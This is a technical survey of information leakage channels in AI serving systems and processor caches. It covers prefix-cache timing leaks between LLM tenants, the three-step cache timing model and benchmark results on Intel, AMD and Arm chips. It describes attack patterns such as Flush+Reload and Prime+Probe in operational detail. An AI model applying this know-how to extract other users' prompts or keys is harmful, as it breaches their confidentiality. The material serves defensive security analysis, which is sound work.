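# Systematic enumeration of information leakage channels in AI accelerators and inference serving systems

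## What a leakage channel is and where one can form when a model is served

A leakage channel carries information from one user of a computer to another through a path that nobody designed for communication. These channels form where users share resources. For example, a program runs slightly slower while another program keeps the memory busy, or slightly faster because another program has already fetched the data it needs, and anyone who can time the program can detect the difference. Computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1970s, at first mainly for military computers that held files at several classification levels. The problem now also affects AI, because a company that serves a large language model (LLM) typically processes the prompts of many customers, or tenants, with the same software and the same graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

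People have found most known channels one at a time, by suspecting a component and building an attack on it. Enumeration tries to list every channel of some kind, so that a designer can close them all or at least know which remain open. This requires a definition of a channel that is precise enough for counting.

### The four parts of a channel

A leakage channel needs a secret, a victim's action that depends on the secret, a medium that the action changes, and an observation that the change affects. Suppose a reference service computes the answer to a question the first time somebody asks it, then stores the answer for an hour. Computing an answer takes 200 milliseconds, and returning a stored one takes 5. Alice asks about the side effects of a particular cancer drug. Ten minutes later Bob, who has a separate account and no access to Alice's records, sends the identical question. He gets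 the answer in 5 milliseconds, so he knows that somebody asked the question within the past hour.

Alice's question is the secret, the lookup is the action, the store of answers is the medium, and the short wait is the observation. If each account had its own store, Bob would learn nothing. The same would be true if the service had held every reply back for 200 milliseconds, at least from timing that one reply. Even without these defenses, the channel reveals little. Bob must guess the question in advance and cannot tell who asked it. Bob's own question also puts the answer into the store, so a later fast reply would not show that anyone else had asked.

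This way of breaking down a channel dates back to at least 1983, when Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* set out minimum criteria for a timing channel. The sender and receiver must both have a clock and be able to reach the same attribute of a shared resource. The sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits, and something must start the two and keep them in order. If the receiver can detect the altered value itself, such as whether a file is locked, Kemmerer calls this a storage channel. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US government's evaluators, reduced a channel to an internal variable, the operations that alter it and the operations that view it.

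*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI software and hardware, lists secrets that can be stolen from an AI system, including the model's weights and architecture, its training data and users' prompts, which may contain medical or financial records.

### Senders, media and observers

In a side channel, the victim leaks a secret through its normal operation. A covert channel is any path not meant for communication that a sender, willing or unwitting, can use to pass information across an isolation boundary. The willing sender is usually a Trojan, a program planted to leak data. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Protection* that collusion between sender and receiver gives the worst case for a channel's bandwidth, because the sender can encode the data in whatever way is easiest for the receiver to read.

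Papers disagree on how covert channels and side channels are related. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) treats covert channels as a subtype of side channels, while *AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues) treats side channels as covert channels whose sender leaks inadvertently. The *AutoCC* definition suits enumeration better because a search for covert channels doesn't have to model anyone's intentions, and hardware without covert channels has no side channels either. However, eliminating all covert channels can be unnecessary. A malicious program in a public cloud can send its data over the internet, so Ge and colleagues try to stop only side channels in that setting.

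Some media keep a trace after the action that left it has ended. They hold microarchitectural state, which is hardware state that programs cannot read directly but that can change their speed or behaviour. The standard example is a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. A request that finds its data there is a cache hit and is fast, and one that does not is a cache miss and is slow. Contention, in which one program waits because another is using the same bus or execution unit, leaves no trace afterwards. *BETA* (2024), a study of automated searches for timing attacks, calls the first kind persistent and the second volatile.

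Leaks through stored state and leaks through contention need different remedies. An operator can clear stored state between users (temporal partitioning) or give each user a separate part of the resource (spatial partitioning). Clearing does nothing about contention, where the operator has to divide the bandwidth or make users take turns. Clearing can also leak information. Ge and colleagues found that emptying a processor's innermost data cache takes longer when the previous program has modified more data, so the duration leaks information unless the operating system pads it to the worst case. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) reported that a timing channel through the branch target buffer, a table of predicted jump destinations, could not be mitigated at all on x86 processors.

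Observers differ in how much access they have to the system. Banerjee and colleagues grade them by access, starting with a remote user who has only the service's public interface. Next come someone with privileged software, such as a rogue administrator, and a tenant who runs programs on the same hardware and reads its performance counters. The last is a person who physically holds the device and can also measure its power draw and electromagnetic emissions. Wang and Oswald note that attacks using these physical measurements do not always require knowledge of the chip's internal design.

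### Noninterference, the standard for "no leak"

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. In plain words, nothing an observer sees may depend on another party's secret. Gligor gives the formal version for a machine that receives inputs from several users and returns outputs to them. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from user Y, let Y(*w*) be the output that Y receives for that last input, and let *w*/X be the same sequence with all of user X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

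Y(*w*) = Y(*w*/X).

In the reference service, *w* is Alice's question followed by Bob's, and *w*/X is Bob's question alone. Bob receives the same text in both cases, but he waits 5 milliseconds in one and 200 in the other. The service therefore passes the test if "output" means only text and fails if it includes time. The formula doesn't determine which meaning is right, so someone has to choose.

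Because the condition covers every sequence, it also catches a secret that surfaces only many requests later. Endless sequences can't be checked one by one, but Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that checking the effect of single inputs is enough. The condition holds if each input from X moves the machine to a state that Y could never tell apart from the previous one by present or later outputs.

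Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, extend the standard to LLM serving, where load and chance make timings vary. They compare two cases: an attacker's request either finds its text in the cache or does not. Everything that tenants observe from then on must have the same probability distribution in both cases, including the content and arrival time of each token returned for every later request, the usage and billing records, and any rejections by the service. This is demanding because it covers every later request. If the reference service delays Bob's reply to 200 milliseconds, its processor is still free for 195 of them, so another tenant's request may start earlier than it would have if Bob's text had not been cached.

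An operator must also decide between whom the condition should hold. A trust domain is a group within which leakage is acceptable. Colleagues who may read each other's prompts could form one. If a reseller passes a thousand strangers' prompts through a single account, each stranger is a separate trust domain, although the provider sees only one customer.

### One prompt's way through a serving system

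A prompt reaches the provider as encrypted packets, and the answer often streams back a few words at a time. The network path is the first resource that the user shares with outsiders, and those along it can see packet sizes and arrival times. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces what happens next in vLLM, an open-source serving engine, as its code stood in August 2025. A front-end server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes, and forwards the request to the least busy copy of the engine. It measures how busy each copy is as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones, so other users' traffic affects which copy handles the request.

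The request then joins a queue. The engine works in steps. In each step, the scheduler selects some requests, the GPU runs the model once for all of them, and the engine releases the results. Processing many requests in one run is called batching, or continuous batching if new requests can join after every step. Each step has a token budget. Sun and Xiao examined the code and documentation of ten mainstream engines and found that all of them work in steps, with default budgets between 768 and 16,384 tokens, and by default admit waiting requests in order of arrival. Tenants share the queue and the budget, so one tenant's long prompt leaves fewer tokens for the requests behind it.

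The GPU processes a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt, in one step or in several chunks, and ends with the first token of the answer. Decode produces the remaining tokens, normally one per step. Prefill mostly uses up arithmetic capacity, while decode mostly uses up memory bandwidth because the GPU must reread all the model's weights for each new token. The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token, including both the wait in the queue and the prefill.

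In each step, vLLM joins the selected requests into one long sequence. It uses masks to restrict each request's attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, to that request's own text. A single program therefore processes different tenants' prompts together. Hardware features that separate programs, such as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits a GPU into instances, cannot separate these prompts from one another.

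The model computes attention keys and values for each token and reuses them for all later tokens, so the engine stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens, and Gordic gives a block's size in each layer as 2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number). With 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers, a block takes 64 kilobytes per layer, or 5 megabytes in a model with 80 layers. All running requests draw their blocks from one pool.

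The same beginning of a prompt always yields the same keys and values, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, so the engine can reuse them when another request starts with the same tokens. A KV cache that allows this reuse is called a prefix cache, and vLLM enables it by default. A cache hit skips the prefill of the shared beginning, which shortens the TTFT but does not speed up decode. Blocks stay available after their request ends, until the engine needs the memory. A prefix cache is thus a production version of the reference service in the example. By default, the engine looks up blocks by their text alone, regardless of who sent the request. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers confine reuse to an organization, workspace or account.

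The engine runs on the GPU, whose cores are grouped into what NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, each with a small level-1 (L1) cache. All groups share a larger level-2 (L2) cache and, behind it, the main GPU memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. NVIDIA's H100 has 256 kilobytes of L1, 50 megabytes of L2 and 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Wang and Oswald. NVIDIA says the newer Blackwell Ultra joins 160 streaming multiprocessors on two pieces of silicon and gives them a shared L2 cache. Programs on the same GPU may therefore share stored state in the caches and contend for cache and memory bandwidth. A program may also be able to read data that the previous one left in memory, since Wang and Oswald observe that GPUs have historically lacked the safeguards that prevent this on a CPU.

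A large model does not fit on one GPU, so operators spread it over several, which exchange intermediate results over fast links. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs this way. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines and move the KV cache between them through a shared storage service. Tenants share link bandwidth in these setups, and the storage service is another place where their data is stored together.

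### What an enumeration must fix first

Collecting every published attack for each stop along this route would produce a useful inventory, but it could not show that nothing else leaks, because each attack proves only that one channel exists. Failed attacks do not help much, since they may only mean that nobody has had the right idea yet.

*Volcano* (2021) demonstrated a side channel through the mesh that connects a processor's cores. In 2018, Ge and colleagues had reasonably judged that side channels through bandwidth alone were "probably impossible", and observed that nobody had demonstrated one on real hardware.

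A systematic method is not enough either. Kemmerer's method builds a matrix of shared-resource attributes and system operations, marks which operations read or modify each attribute, and then adds the indirect reads. Kemmerer claimed that this gives more assurance than an ad hoc search, but explicitly offered no guarantee. Gligor gives an example in which a matrix for three file-system variables of the Xenix operating system was built from the reference manuals. Compared with an automated analysis of the source code, it missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Tools that flag every conceivable flow raise false alarms instead. One analysis of a Honeywell system left 68 suspicious flows, of which only 14 caused channels.

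An enumeration can therefore be complete only relative to a description of the system, and four choices make up that description. Its makers must fix the units in which information might sit, the operations that users can perform, the observations that count, and the parts they assume to be isolated or leave out. The three-step model of cache attacks, for instance, takes a single cache block as its unit. Other work has chosen very differently:

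| | Kemmerer | Orenes-Vera and colleagues | Sun and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Attributes of shared resources, such as a file's lock | Every register and memory cell in one hardware module | Texts in a cache that several accounts share |
| Operations | The system's own, such as opening or locking a file | Anything the victim can legally run, then a switch to the spy | Any requests within the provider's rate limits |
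| Observations | A changed value or response time | Any visible difference, down to one clock cycle | Time, content, usage, billing and errors |
| Assumed or left out | Only one process runs at a time | The operating system is correct; users take turns; nothing outside the module counts | The attacker cannot use the victim's account; the victim's answer lengths are fixed |

The last row deserves the most suspicion, because a search cannot reveal channels it did not cover. Orenes-Vera and colleagues have users take turns, which excludes all contention between programs running at the same time. Sun and Xiao do not list media. They state their requirement on what tenants observe, which "needs no list", but such a requirement does not by itself identify which component to repair. Their proofs also assume that a step's duration depends on the number and length of its requests, not on the content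 of cached text. That holds for the dense models they study. The proofs do not cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to different parts of the network according to its content.

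## Listing every cache timing attack from the states of one cache block

The three-step model treats a timing attack on a processor's cache as three operations on a single cache block. Each operation brings data into the block or removes data from it, and the attacker observes only how long the last one takes. *Cache Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability Checking with Computation Tree Logic* (Deng, Xiong and Szefer, 2018) proposed the first version, and the same three Yale researchers revised it twice in 2019. The model is narrow enough for a short script to go through every combination of operations, but some real leaks fall outside it.

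### How addresses compete for a block

A CPU cache stores data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. Part of each memory address, the index, determines which set of blocks may hold its data. A 32-kilobyte L1 data cache with eight blocks per set, the usual arrangement on the Intel chips that the researchers later tested, has 64 sets. Addresses 4,096 bytes apart therefore map to the same set, and new data evicts old data when all eight blocks are full. The model simplifies this to one block that holds one piece of data at a time.

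The victim accesses a secret address u, which depends on confidential data. For example, AES encryption software looks up table entries whose positions depend on the key. The attacker knows where the table is and roughly what the program does, and can make the victim run it, for instance by requesting a decryption. The attacker can also time both its own operations and the victim's. Real attackers often know less or can do less, but an attempt at a complete list should start from a strong attacker.

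The attacker knows three other addresses that all map to the target block. Address a and its alias both lie in the table. In an 8-kilobyte table, they could be two entries 4,096 bytes apart. Address d lies outside the table, for example in the attacker's own memory. The attacker wants to find out whether u is a, is the alias, or does not map to this block.

Each step either accesses an address, which brings its data into the block, or invalidates it, which removes the data. A program can invalidate data with a flush instruction or by writing to the same address on another processor core. After such a write, the hardware discards the first core's outdated copy under the cache coherence protocol, the rules that keep the cores' copies consistent.

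Deng, Xiong and Szefer (2019), in *Analysis of Secure Caches Using a Three-Step Model for Timing-Based Attacks*, defined 17 states in which a step can leave the block. The letter A or V shows whether the attacker or the victim acted:

| What the step does | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses the secret address u | none | V_u |
| Accesses a | A_a | V_a |
| Accesses the alias | A_alias | V_alias |
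| Accesses d | A_d | V_d |
| Invalidates u | none | V_u^inv |
| Invalidates a | A_a^inv | V_a^inv |
| Invalidates the alias | A_alias^inv | V_alias^inv |
| Invalidates d | A_d^inv | V_d^inv |
| Empties the block, whatever it held | A^inv | V^inv |
| Leaves contents unknown to the attacker | ★ | (same state) |

Two states are missing because the attacker does not know u and so cannot choose to access or invalidate it. Invalidating address a guarantees only that a is absent, since the block may still hold something else. Each of the three steps can be in any of 17 states, which gives 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 patterns.

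### Sorting the patterns

Most of these patterns reveal nothing. To find those that do, the researchers wrote a simulator that replaces u in each pattern with a, then with the alias, then with an address outside the block, and computes whether the last step is fast or slow in each case. An access is fast if it hits. An invalidation is fast if the data was not cached, because the processor has nothing to remove.

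| Pattern | u is a | u is the alias | u is outside the block | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_a^inv → V_u → A_a (Flush+Reload) | fast | slow | slow | strong |
| A_d → V_u → A_d (Prime+Probe) | slow | slow | fast | strong |
| ★ → V_u → A_a^inv | slow | fast | either | weak |
| A_a → V_u → A_d | slow | slow | slow | ineffective |
| A_a^inv → A_d → A_a | slow | slow | slow | ineffective |

In Flush+Reload, the attacker flushes a, waits for the victim to access u, and then times an access to a. If u is a, the victim has just brought it back, so the attacker gets a hit. If u is the alias, the block now holds the alias's data, and if u is outside the block, the victim's access leaves a absent, so the attacker gets a miss in both cases. A fast access therefore means that u is a. Szefer (2019) points out in *Three-Step Models for Timing Channels in Processor Caches and TLBs* that this works only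 if the attacker and victim share the data, as two programs that use the same software library may.

Prime+Probe needs no shared data. The attacker loads d from its own memory, waits for the victim's access, and then times another access to d. This access misses if u is a or the alias, because the victim's data has evicted d, and hits if u is outside the block. The attacker learns whether u has the same index as d but cannot tell a from the alias. Deng and colleagues still class the pattern as strong, because under their definition a timing need only identify either u itself or its index unambiguously.

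The third pattern in the table is weak. The victim's behaviour affects the timing, but the attacker cannot determine u from it because they do not know what the block held at the start. If u is outside the block, a may or may not already be in the block, so the final flush may be slow or fast. A slow flush therefore means that u is either a or outside the block, and a fast one means that u is either the alias or outside the block.

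The fourth pattern includes the victim's secret access but ends with an access to d, which is absent in all three cases. The last pattern has no step that involves u, so its timing cannot depend on u and the attacker learns nothing about it. The same is true of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 patterns, because 15 of the 17 states do not involve u. The simulator classed 132 of the other 1,538 patterns as strong, 572 as weak and 834 as ineffective.

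Many of the survivors duplicate one another, so a second script removed the repeats by three rules:

- If two neighbouring steps both use addresses that the attacker knows, only the second matters. A_d → A_a → V_u is the same as ★ → A_a → V_u.
- Swapping a and its alias throughout a pattern does not make a new attack. V_u → A_alias → V_u repeats V_u → A_a → V_u.
- If the victim accesses u and then immediately invalidates it, or the reverse, only the second of the two steps matters.

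This left 72 strong and 64 weak types. Of the strong ones, 29 matched attacks in the literature and 43 did not. Eight of the 72 are versions of Flush+Reload that differ only in how *a* leaves the block in the first step and who removes it, so the total is not a count of separate holes in a processor. Each type is also only a possibility in the model, and tests are needed to show whether a given chip has a measurable difference.

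### Why the count rose from 28 to 88

The number of types has changed with each version of the model:

| | 2018 | 2019, first revision | 2019, second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States of the block | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| Patterns examined | 150 | 4,913 | 4,913 |
| Timings told apart | 2 | 2 | 66 |
| Strong types | 28 | 72 | 88 |
| Weak types | not a separate class | 64 | 80 |

The first version gave the cache block six possible states. The attacker or the victim had loaded a known address (two states), the attacker or the victim had removed whatever the block held (two states), the victim had accessed an unknown address, or the block's contents were unknown. Deng and colleagues left out the last state in the second and third steps, where it would only destroy information, which gave 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 three-step patterns. They found 28 types of attack, eight of them new.

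They also wrote each attack type as a formula in computation tree logic, a language for statements about the possible futures of a system. Prime+Probe is EF(E(E(A_1 U V_x) U A_1)), where A_1 is the attacker's access to a known address and V_x is the victim's access to an unknown one. E means "on some path", F "eventually" and U "until", so the formula holds if the cache can ever go through the states A_1, V_x and A_1 in that order. A designer could check such formulas against a model of the cache's control logic, following each path for only three accesses.

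The first revision split a, its alias and d into separate states and added the removal of one chosen address. The increase from 28 to 72 therefore comes largely from finer categories, and Deng and colleagues warn that the two lists cannot be compared directly.

The next increase, from 72 to 88, came from modelling a more realistic processor. A miss can take very different amounts of time depending on where the data is, which a single "slow" category hides. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Caches' Vulnerability to Timing Attacks* (Deng, Xiong and Szefer, 2019) models two cores, each with three levels of cache. Data may be in any of these six places, and it may be clean (identical to the copy in main memory) or dirty (modified since), which gives 12 cases. Clean data may also be in both cores' caches at once, in any of 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels. In the last case, the data is only in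 main memory. Reading, writing and flushing can each take a different time in each case, so there are 3 × (12 + 9 + 1) = 66 timings.

Running the same 4,913 patterns through a simulator with 66 timings produced 32 new strong types, all of which begin with two invalidations. One is A^inv → V_u^inv → A_a, in which the attacker empties the block, the victim invalidates u, and the attacker reads a. With only two timings this is ineffective, because a is absent from the block whatever u is, so the last read is always slow. With more timings, it can work if the victim invalidates u by writing to it on another core. If u is a, the attacker's read fetches the fresh copy of a from that core's cache. Otherwise the read goes to main memory. Both reads are misses, but they can take different times, and the attacker can use the difference to learn whether u is a.

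The same change turned 16 of the earlier strong types into weak ones, so the new total is 72 − 16 + 32 = 88. Deng and colleagues attribute the reclassification to the presence of several cores. All 16 start by loading d or the alias to push a out of the block. A flush instruction removes a from every cache, but loading a competing address removes it only from that block. Copies may remain in a lower level or on another core, which probably explains why the final timing became ambiguous.

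*Understanding the Insecurity of Processor Caches Due to Timing-Based Vulnerabilities* (Deng, Xiong and Szefer, 2021), a later summary of the derivation, gives 203 preliminary types before removing repeats and sorts the final 88 into 27 named groups. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) uses this version's 17 states, 66 timings and 88 types to test another family of processors.

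The simulation uses 66 distinct timings, which is deliberately pessimistic because many of them overlap on real chips. An attacker who cannot tell two timings apart cannot use an attack type that depends on the difference, so the 88 types are an upper limit for any one processor that behaves like the model.

### What the categories predict about defences

Deng and colleagues call a type internal if only the victim acts in the second and third steps, and external otherwise. Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe are external. Daniel Bernstein's 2005 attack on AES exploited an internal type, V_u → V_a → V_u. The victim loads u, then loads a for some unrelated reason, then returns to u. If loading a evicted u, the victim runs more slowly, and an attacker can detect this by timing the victim's work without ever accessing the cache.

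This division matters because partitioning a cache does little against internal types. Deng and colleagues reviewed 18 published secure cache designs by hand, since most had no public source code that a tool could analyse. Giving attacker and victim separate parts of the cache stops the attacker from evicting the victim's data, so Prime+Probe fails, but the victim can still evict its own data. Some partitioned designs also let one party get a hit on data that the other has loaded, which leaves Flush+Reload possible.

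Designs that introduce randomness can do better against internal types, but they also have gaps. The Random Fill cache responds to a miss on sensitive data by loading a random neighbour instead, so a later hit no longer shows which address the victim used. However, it does not randomise the initial load of the sensitive data, so it fails against V_u → A_d → V_u, which most of the other designs stop. A designer who tested only against the best-known attacks could easily miss this gap, so a systematic list is useful in practice even if it is not perfect.

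The second way of sorting types concerns what the attacker learns. In 2018 and early 2019, the researchers distinguished types that rely on a hit from types that rely on a miss. That stopped working once they had types that compare two kinds of miss. Deng, Matyunin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Cache Attacks on Arm Processors and Secure Caches*, define the replacement categories by the same three cases for u:

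- Address-based types separate u = a from the other two cases, so they can confirm an exact address. Flush+Reload is one.
- Set-based types reveal only the index of u, usually by separating addresses that map to the block from those that do not. Prime+Probe with d is one.
- Set-or-address types can do either, depending on which operations the two parties use.

Prime+Probe moves into the third category if the attacker primes with a instead of d. If the victim writes to u and u equals a, the attacker's final read of a may get its data from the write buffer, a small queue of pending writes, and take a different amount of time than an ordinary hit.

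Of the 88 types, 40 are address-based, 24 are set-based and 24 can be either. Each group is half internal and half external types. Address-based types usually compare an L1 cache hit with a main memory access, and the timing difference is large and easy to see. Set-based types usually compare L1 with L2, where the difference is small.

### Why three steps are supposed to be enough

The list is complete only if no attack needs a fourth step. Deng and colleagues argue that none does by considering how many operations an attack contains. A single operation has nothing to interfere with. Two operations correspond to the patterns that begin with ★, and the simulator found only weak types among these, such as ★ → A_a → V_u. In 2018 the researchers had found no two-step attacks, so even this part of the argument depends on how weak a leak must be to be ignored.

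For longer sequences they give rules for shortening. They first cut the sequence wherever the attacker loses track of the block or somebody empties it, since nothing before that point can affect what follows. They then merge neighbouring steps. Two accesses to known addresses leave the same data in the block as the second alone, and two accesses to u leave the same data as one. Where it does not change the result, they also swap steps to bring more of them together. For example, the five steps

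A_a → A_d → V_u → V_u → A_d

shrink to A_d → V_u → A_d, which is Prime+Probe.

After merging, each remaining pattern either has at most three steps or contains two neighbouring steps that no rule can combine, such as A_a followed by V_u. The researchers checked these pairs by hand and found that adding a step before or after one either allowed more merging or completed a three-step pattern already on the list. If they are right, a cache that prevents every listed type of attack also prevents every longer attack on a single block. The result covers only whether a leak exists, not how much information an attacker can collect by repeating a pattern thousands of times or running it on many blocks.

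Deng and colleagues also tried to confirm the list by running all 4,913 patterns on nine processor configurations. Some patterns that should have been harmless showed timing differences, which the researchers dismissed as false positives. The patterns that showed differences on every processor all had ★ or an emptied block in the second or third step, states that ordinary programs can only approximate. This explanation is reasonable, but it covers only the anomalies common to all the processors, and the researchers left out the detailed analysis for lack of space. They report finding no further types, but the experiment supports the list less firmly than that suggests.

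### What a single block leaves out

The case for studying one block is that all blocks follow the same rules, so whatever holds for one holds for the rest. Szefer's version is that the replacement policy, the rule for choosing which data to evict, is the same for every block. But blocks that follow the same rules can still affect one another, because a replacement policy chooses among the blocks in a set, commonly by comparing how recently each was used.

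In a two-block cache set that evicts the least recently used data, one block holds the victim's data v, and the other holds the attacker's data p, which the attacker loaded later. If the victim then uses v again, the access is a hit, so no data enters or leaves the cache, and the state in the one-block model does not change. But p is now the least recently used. When the attacker loads a third item into the set, it evicts p if the victim used v again and evicts v otherwise. The attacker then times an access to p to learn whether the victim used v again.

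In this example, the order in which the blocks were used carries the information, and none of the 17 states includes that order. The merging rules also fail when order matters. A_a followed by A_d leaves the same data in a single block as A_d alone, but in a set of several blocks it may leave a different order of use, so the earlier step can still matter.

Researchers have demonstrated such leaks on real processors. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (2021) describes an attack on both Intel and AMD chips that exploits the order in which cache blocks were used. Another attack, Reload+Refresh, uses Intel's replacement policies to monitor a victim's accesses without evicting the victim's data. A third exploits AMD's way predictor, the component that guesses which block of a set holds the requested data.

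Deng and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the replacement policy. They also exclude attacks on cache directories, which record which cores hold copies of which data, and they test only the L1 data cache. They expect that replacement and directories could be modeled by adding states while keeping three steps. They may be right, but someone would have to show again that three steps are enough for the larger model, because the existing argument relies on merging rules that assume only the block's contents matter.

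Other leaks occur inside a block. The 2021 survey notes that some caches divide each block into banks, and two accesses to the same bank can delay each other. An attacker who measures the delay learns which part of a block the victim used. The three-step model cannot represent this leak because it treats the block as indivisible and because the delay comes from contention rather than stored state. The model also cannot represent the mesh channel from *Volcano*, since that channel relies on contention too.

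Replacement policy also affects how hard the listed attacks are to carry out. According to Deng, Matyunin and colleagues, it matters for the steps that evict or probe data in 48 of the 88 types. Many Arm cores choose at random what to evict, so an attacker who tries to fill a set may evict some of their own data. To address this, Deng, Matyunin and colleagues loaded one item fewer than the set can hold, which leaves one block of the set unobserved, and repeated each step ten times.

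*Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) quantifies how the eviction policy affects attacks on caches with eight blocks per set. An attacker needed about 4,000 rounds of Prime+Probe for 90% confidence of success when the cache evicted the least recently used data, and nearly 24,000 when the choice was partly random. Both caches have the same entry in the list of attack types, although one takes about six times as many rounds to attack.

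### The same method for address translations

Processors also have a translation look-aside buffer (TLB), which caches recent translations of programs' virtual addresses into physical ones. A TLB entry covers a whole page of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, so a TLB leak locates u less precisely than a leak from a 64-byte cache block. Even so, an earlier attack, TLBleed, used TLB timing to extract RSA keys with a 92% success rate. Defences for the data cache do not stop such attacks.

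In *Secure TLBs*, Deng, Xiong and Szefer (2019) applied the three-step method to a single TLB entry. They used only ten states, because most processors do not let ordinary programs remove a chosen translation. Seven states are the kinds of access from the cache model, two are an entry emptied by either party, and one is unknown contents. A script reduced the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 patterns to 34, and they eliminated another ten by hand. Of the remaining 24 types, eight matched the two attacks that others had already published and 16 were new.

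Ordinary TLBs label each entry with the process it belongs to, which stops 10 of the 24 types because one process cannot get a hit on another's entry. Partitioning the TLB between attacker and victim stops four more. The other ten are internal, and here too partitioning does not help. The researchers' random-fill design stopped all 24 in simulation. Their analysis leaves out contention for the TLB's ports, leaks through the order in which entries are used, and the separate caches that some processors use while looking up a translation.

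The ten-state list depends on what programs can do. If a program can remove one chosen translation, and the time this takes depends on whether the translation was there, seven more states become possible. Deng and colleagues list 48 additional types for that case, for a total of 72, the same as for data caches with two timings. On some processors running Linux, a program can already remove a single translation by changing the access permissions of one of its own memory pages.

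## Testing the listed attacks on real processors and searching without a list

Deng and colleagues wrote scripts that turn each of the 88 strong types into test programs, to find out which types work on actual chips. The programs carry out the three steps with known addresses, so they steal nothing, and check whether the duration of the last step depends on which address was used for u.

### From 88 types to 1,094 programs

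A type specifies what each step does to the cache block, but a program can usually perform each step in two ways. An access can be a read or a write, and an invalidation can be a flush or a write from another core. Three steps with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variants. If the attacker and the victim use the same core, they can take turns or run simultaneously as two hardware threads (hyper-threading), which doubles the number to 16. Of the 1,094 programs in total, 390 have the two parties take turns on one core, 390 use hyper-threading, 90 run the parties on different cores, and 224 involve only the victim.

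Each program tries the three possible cases for u and times the last step 600 times in each. It works on eight cache sets at once to make the signal stand out from the noise. Welch's t-test then compares the cases in pairs, giving the probability of a difference between two averages at least as large as the one measured if the true averages were equal. Deng and colleagues treat a difference as real if that probability is below 0.05%, and they count a leak if one case differs from both others.

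At this threshold, random noise should cause less than one false alarm per full run of 1,094 programs. Real timing differences with other causes are a bigger problem. For example, some cache sets are slightly slower than others. So if the last step involves u, the program immediately repeats it. The result of the repeat no longer depends on u, so the program uses it as a baseline for that set.

The Cache Timing Vulnerability Score is the number of vulnerability types, out of 88, for which at least one variant leaks, so a lower score is better. The score doesn't measure how fast a secret leaks, so a type with a large, reliable timing difference counts the same as one with a difference of a few clock cycles.

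### Scores on Intel and AMD chips

Deng and colleagues tested six Intel and two AMD processors. They tested one two-chip Intel machine twice, once with the two cores on the same chip and once with them on different chips, for a total of nine configurations. Scores ranged from 50 for the AMD FX-8150 to 73 for two Intel Xeons.

| Kind of type | On the list | Found in all nine configurations | Found in at least one |
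|---|---|---|---|
| Address-based | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Set-based | 24 | 0 | 16 |
| Set-or-address | 24 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 88 | 47 | 79 |

Nine types did not appear on any of the tested chips, and eight of them were set-based. Four of these depend on distinguishing whether a write from another core invalidates modified data in the L1 or the L2 cache, but the two invalidations take almost the same time on those chips.

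The FX-8150 may have scored low for reasons other than a safer cache. AMD's time counter is less accurate than Intel's, and 390 of the programs could not run on the chip because it has no hyper-threading. The lack of hyper-threading probably matters less, since two Intel machines without it still scored 61 and 66.

Earlier attacks normally timed a read, but the tests showed that timing a write can also reveal information. Of the 44 types that end with an access, 38 leaked on at least one machine when the program timed a read, and 34 did when it timed a write.

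Deng and colleagues report that running all 4,913 patterns yielded no further types. At best, this supports the way their simulator sorted the patterns. It is little evidence for the choice of 17 states or the limit of three steps, because every program stayed within both.

### Phones and secure cache designs

In 2021, Deng and colleagues ran the suite on 34 mobile devices with Arm processors, accessed through three cloud services for testing phone apps. Ordinary programs on these devices can't access a cycle-accurate clock, so the researchers used a system call for timing and repeated each test more than 30,000 times. Many phones combine fast "big" cores with low-power "little" cores that have smaller caches, so the researchers also tested all four pairings of the two core types.

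The average number of types found ranged from 76 for devices with Qualcomm's Kryo 260 cores to all 88 for those with the Kryo 585. These scores are higher than those of the Intel chips, but they don't show that Arm chips leak more, because the two studies' scores aren't comparable. With 50 times as many repetitions, a t-test can detect differences about seven times smaller, other things being equal.

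On a Google Pixel 2, the researchers deliberately gave the programs wrong values for the cache's size, its block size or the number of blocks per set. The number of attack types that worked fell from 82 to between 75 and 80. The losses were mostly set-based types, which require the attacker to know which addresses compete for a set. Keeping a cache's layout secret is therefore a weak defence, and a tester who works from a wrong data sheet will miss real leaks.

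The suite also runs on simulated processors, so designers can test caches that nobody has built. Deng and colleagues simulated two, including the partition-locked (PL) cache, in which a program can lock its sensitive data so that nothing evicts it. Locking stopped Flush+Reload and the other address-based types, but some set-based types still worked if their steps used writes. The PL cache's designers had not considered the write buffer, which is outside the cache. A write could move locked data into that buffer, where the lock no longer held it.

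The other design was the Random Fill cache. Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe and several other types still worked when the cache chose the random neighbour to load from only 5 blocks. When it chose from 128, the suite detected nothing. This conflicts with the researchers' earlier review by hand, which found a gap in the first load of sensitive data. The difference may arise because the simulated version appears to randomise every miss, including the first. If so, the 128-block result holds only for that version.

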